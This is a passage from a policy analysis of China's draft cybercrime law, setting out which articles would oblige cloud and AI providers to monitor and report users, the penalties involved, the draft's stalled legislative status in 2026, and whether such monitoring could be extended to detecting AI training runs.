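Article 42 would require AI service providers to look for users who commit offences with their services or generate malicious code in bulk. Providers would have to keep records and report these users to the police. Under this rule, a cloud company that sells access to its own chatbot would have to monitor the chatbot's users, but not a customer who is training a rival model on rented chips. Article 42 would also require network operators to assess the crime risks of new technology at key moments, such as its launch, so a developer could have to assess its own model after training and before release.

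Article 15 is more relevant to concerns about dangerous models. It would require anyone who makes, sells or provides software that can break into or control computer systems to file with the police and other authorities, and to register the true identity of buyers and users. An AI model that can hack into networks might fit that description. The duty would then depend on what the model can do, which is also the ultimate concern of the Western compute proposals. But it would again fall on the maker or seller of the tool, not on the company that rented out the chips.

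| Article | Who must comply | Duty or ban | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Customers for access, hosting and similar services | Register identity, installation address and scope of use | Up to RMB 200,000, or one to ten times illegal income of RMB 20,000 or more; up to 15 days' detention if serious; possible blacklisting |
| 15 | Makers, sellers and providers of hacking and similar tools | File with the authorities; register buyers and users | Confiscation; up to RMB 500,000, or one to ten times illegal income of RMB 50,000 or more; up to 15 days' detention if serious |
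| 16 | Telecom, financial and internet companies | Repeat identity checks | Order to correct, with a warning, public criticism or RMB 50,000–500,000; if serious, RMB 500,000–5 million and possible loss of licence |
| 19 | Everyone | No cloud service or compute rental for people known to be breaking the law online | Up to RMB 500,000, or one to ten times illegal income of RMB 50,000 or more; possible loss of licence; up to 15 days' detention if serious |
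| 39 and 42 | Cloud and AI service providers | Monitor, block and, for AI services, report misuse | Same as Article 16 |

In serious cases under Articles 16, 39 and 42, responsible staff could also be fined RMB 10,000 to 200,000. The amounts for providers match those in the Fraud Law. None of the draft's 68 articles mentions how much compute a customer rents or requires a report when somebody trains a model.

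### Where the draft stands

As of early December 2026, the draft has no legal force. The ministry took comments until 2 March, as the law firm CMS reports in *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Business registration requirement in Law on the Prevention and Control of Cybercrime* (2026) lists the draft's status as "processing consultation". The next formal step is for the State Council to submit a bill to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress.

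The cybercrime law does not seem imminent. NPC Observer lists it as a backup item in the Standing Committee's plans for every year from 2021 to 2025. The 2026 plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划*, does not include it among the 15 bills carried over from earlier sessions, the 19 for a first reading, or the projects in preparation. The Standing Committee can add bills during the year, but the proposed agendas for its August and November sessions, published by Legal Daily and Xinhua, do not include the draft either.

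In March, Nie (2026) wrote in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* that the law would probably pass by late 2027, before the current legislature's term ends. That is still possible, though the draft made no visible progress in the legislature over the next nine months. Nie also thought economic agencies keen on foreign investment might soften some details.

A rule about training compute may be more likely to come from AI legislation. In its 2026 agenda, the State Council promises faster work on a comprehensive AI law and better rules on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The Standing Committee's plan lists the "healthy development" of AI only as a topic for research and drafting. Neither entry shows that officials intend to make cloud companies report their customers.

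### Could this monitoring extend to AI training?

China could plausibly add AI training to what providers already watch for, since they have monitoring staff, measure every customer's use and are used to reporting to the police. The draft would also give officials two ways to expand the list without a new statute. Article 34 lets mandatory national standards set out providers' duties in detail, and Article 51 lets the police and state security agencies require organisations to take measures against threats to national security.

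Cryptocurrency mining is a useful precedent because cloud companies had to learn to recognise a kind of computation, regardless of who the customer was or whether anyone had complained. In 2021 China's economic planning agency and other bodies ordered a crackdown on mining, partly because of the electricity it consumed. Cloud companies now scan for mining software and can shut down servers that run it.

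Cryptocurrency miners are easier to recognise than developers of dangerous models. Mining programs are well known, and they usually connect to shared services whose addresses a provider can put on a list. The authorities also want all mining to stop, so the provider doesn't have to tell acceptable mining from unacceptable mining. Most AI training, however, is legal and officially encouraged, so a provider that detected it would still have to work out what the model was for. The same chips running in the same pattern could produce a tutoring program or a tool for writing computer viruses.

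Fraud monitoring is even less suited to detecting training runs, because it relies on content, contacts with victims and links to known offenders, and a training run may have none of these. The draft's definition of cybercrime also covers only crimes, and training a powerful model is not in itself a crime. Article 51's reference to national security is broader, but the police or state security would decide each case, probably out of public view.

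Privacy is a further objection. Human Rights Watch argues that Articles 34 to 51 would make companies constantly monitor their users, and cites a United Nations expert's 2018 warning against laws that require proactive monitoring of content. Nie expects the threat of large fines to push companies into monitoring more than the law requires. If officials added a vague duty to detect "dangerous training", a cautious provider might start inspecting customers' data and code, including those of researchers and commercial competitors.

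A reporting rule based on scale would avoid most of that intrusion. The provider would only have to report to the regulator those customers whose use passed a set number of chip-hours, and it already records their use for billing. The rule would depend little on fraud monitoring and would work whether or not the Draft Cybercrime Law passed. For the second company in the example, the report would give its name, a 30-day period and a total of 720,000 chip-hours, but an official would still have to ask what the company had trained.
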